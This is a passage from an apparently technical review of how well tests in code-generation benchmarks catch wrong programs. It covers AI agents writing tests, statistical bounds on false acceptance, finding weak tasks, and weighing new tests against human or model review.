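Other models' mistakes were a much better guide to which tests to keep than branches or mutants. The last two rows differ by only 1.8 points, but the loss is larger as a share of what the full tests added. The full tests caught 20 wrong programs by GPT-4 that the original tests had accepted, and the reduced tests missed three of them, or 15 per cent. They also missed three of 16 by ChatGPT. For the other 17 models in the comparison, the difference was at most one task.

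GPT-4 and ChatGPT were the strongest models in the group, and they probably made some mistakes that no weaker model had made. The same may happen with any new model that is better than those whose programs guided the selection. The reduced tests make sense for work that needs many runs, such as comparing versions of a model during development. For a published score, the full tests are worth the extra computing time.

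### Can agents replace human test writers?

On contest problems, tests written by AI agents nearly match the official ones. In the AtCoder audit, each of the five agents came within 1.7 percentage points of the official tests on known wrong programs.

Whole applications are harder to test. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents specifications of 165 command-line applications, with a median length of about 5,600 words, and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The agents did not see the applications. The researchers then discarded any test that failed on the real program and ran the rest on an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement.

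| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that pass on the real program | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 |

The better agents interpreted the specifications correctly but did not test thoroughly. Nearly all their tests were valid, and when Claude Opus 5 wrote the applications instead of the tests, its programs passed 91.8 per cent of the reference tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain.

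One of the applications, the code search tool ast-grep, has a command that accepts several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught it, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried only one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that the result was long and contained some command names, so the mutant passed.

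Being able to run the correct reference program barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol, the only agent tested this way, catch more mutants. The share it caught rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 per cent, although the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4 to 98.4 per cent. Its main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test, not working out the right answer. More reasoning made a larger difference. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the share of mutants caught from 31.3 to 46.5 per cent and the cost per application from $0.45 to $2.40.

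Combining agents helped less. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54 per cent of all 12,130 mutants, and adding the tests from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 59 per cent. At the prices in the table, Claude Opus 5's tests cost about 26 cents per mutant caught, while the other two agents' tests cost about 76 cents per additional mutant caught.

No human test writers took part, so these results do not show that people would do better. The reference tests catch every mutant only because the researchers dropped any mutant that its intended test missed. A coding agent wrote the reference tests too, with access to the developers' tests and the running program. The mutants are also unusually hard to catch, since 73 per cent of them fail exactly one reference test. A set of tests that misses half of such mutants might still catch most ordinary bugs.

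The agents' task was also easier because they had more complete specifications than most real projects have. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5 per cent of mutants using the researchers' specification and 4.0 per cent using the documentation.

Agents can probably take over most of the test writing if they are shown where the gaps are. SWE-ABS and PROBE do this by showing the model a wrong patch that the tests accept. Agents seldom look for such gaps on their own. Claude Opus 5 tried to make its own mutants for only 33 of the 165 applications, and no other agent in that analysis did so for more than 12. People are harder to replace in judging whether a test requires something that nobody requested.

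### When to stop adding tests

Suppose a benchmark's builders run their finished tests on *n* wrong patches and the tests reject every one. The true rate of false acceptance, *a*, could still be above zero. If each wrong patch has a chance *a* of passing, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *a* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *a*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *a* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

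The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Wrong patches, all rejected | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Lowering the bound soon takes much more work. Going from 30 patches to 100 lowers it by more than six points, but the next 200 lower it by only two, and someone has to confirm that each of those patches is wrong.

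The same arithmetic applies to checks for false rejection. Even if the 66 PROBE rejections that Li and colleagues upheld were a random sample and every judgment was right, up to 4.5 per cent of PROBE's rejections could be mistakes. A reviewer overturned none of the sampled findings in the AtCoder audit, and Xie and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula to put the upper bound on mistaken findings at 1.87 per cent.

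The rule requires the wrong patches to be independent of one another and representative of what solvers will submit. Mutants rarely meet either condition.

Mutants are not a fair sample of mistakes if the builders wrote the tests to reject them. The finished tests then reject every mutant by design, and the count doesn't measure how well they catch other mistakes. Mutants also change only a few details of the reference patch, whereas a solver may have misread the issue and written something quite different.

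Many mutants are also not independent, since one model may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Agents' patches can have this problem too. In the Django password task, 25 patches left out the same conversion to a string. Treating them as independent would give an upper bound of about 12 per cent. But a test that catches one catches them all, so they are closer to a single observation, for which the bound is 95 per cent.

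A better sample would take many tasks and, for each, pick one wrong patch at random from those written by agents that played no part in building the tests. If the tests rejected all 100 patches in a sample of 100 tasks, the benchmark's average false acceptance rate would probably be below 3 per cent, though a few tasks could still have very weak tests. The bound would also go out of date once newer agents made different mistakes, as happened with UTBoost's tests.

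### Finding the tasks worth strengthening

A small sample of solutions can show where the tests are weak before anyone works on improving them. Zhang's advance check for the training experiment needed only 16 programs per task, or 4,000 for the 250 training tasks.

This flagged 77 of the 250 tasks, or 31 per cent. During training, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other 173. If the rewarded programs were spread evenly over the tasks, the flagged tasks would account for about 91 per cent of the failures. Many of the failures came from faulty extra tests rather than wrong programs, but a builder would want to know about those tasks too.

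The sample has to contain enough programs that pass the original tests. If a fifth of the passing programs for a task are wrong, a sample with 16 passing programs will include at least one wrong one 97 per cent of the time, but a sample with four will do so only 59 per cent of the time. Zhang found three tasks, one for each model, that had looked sound in the sample but on which more than half of the rewarded programs later failed the extra tests. The samples for these tasks had 16 programs each, of which only one, four and one had passed the original tests. Zhang calculates that even if four programs pass the original tests and none fails the extra ones, the result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 60 per cent. Hard tasks therefore need more samples, or samples from a stronger model.

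Zhang could use EvalPlus's extra tests to spot suspicious programs, but most repository benchmarks have no second set of tests. Their builders can instead compare the sampled patches with each other and with the reference patch. If two patches pass all the tests but behave differently on an input that the issue covers, the task is worth checking, because either one of the patches is wrong or the issue doesn't specify which behavior is correct.

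Results from earlier tasks in the same project can also help decide where to spend effort. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 18 of 22 Astropy tasks and 35 of 44 Sphinx tasks, but only 9 of 32 scikit-learn tasks. At $2.50 per attempt, that is about $3 per strengthened task for Astropy and $9 for scikit-learn.

The number of solvers affected also matters. A weak test distorts scores only when incorrect patches pass it. It is best to start with tasks where many passing patches look doubtful, especially if those patches come from solvers with similar scores.

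### More tests or more review

The difference between two models' scores is their true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is the rate of false acceptance and *b* is the rate of false rejection. New tests are meant to lower *a*, while reviewing existing tests for unfair demands mainly lowers *b*, so the multiplier can also be used to compare spending on new tests with spending on review.

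| | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| New tests halve *a* | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Review halves *b* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Heavily strengthened tests | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| The same, after review halves *b* | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

Adding even a perfect set of tests to the heavily strengthened ones could raise the multiplier only from 0.68 to 0.70, so any further money should go to review.

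Reviewing a benchmark's tests takes much less time than reviewing every patch that passes them. At ten minutes each, reading the tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take 83 hours, while reading the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents would take 1,840 hours. The reviewed tests can also grade the next agent, whose patches would otherwise need their own review.

Reviewing a random sample of patches is still worth the effort to estimate how inflated a score is. Reviewing 100 passing patches would take about 17 hours. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate among passing patches would be 20 per cent, give or take 8 points. That is accurate enough to show that a score of 78 per cent is too high, but not to rank two agents whose scores are 2 points apart.

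Model review is much cheaper than human review but less dependable where it matters most. Zhang cites a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed. Zhang also found, in a small exploratory test, that two leading models were poor at recognising errors in their own programs that the original tests had missed. Even the best reviewer did far worse on such errors than on errors in a weaker model's programs.

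The SWE-bench Pro audit supports this, since the agents reviewing the tasks blamed weak tests less than half as often as the engineers did. A model's objection to a patch is more useful when it includes an input that makes the patch fail, because a person then only has to judge whether that input and the expected result are fair.
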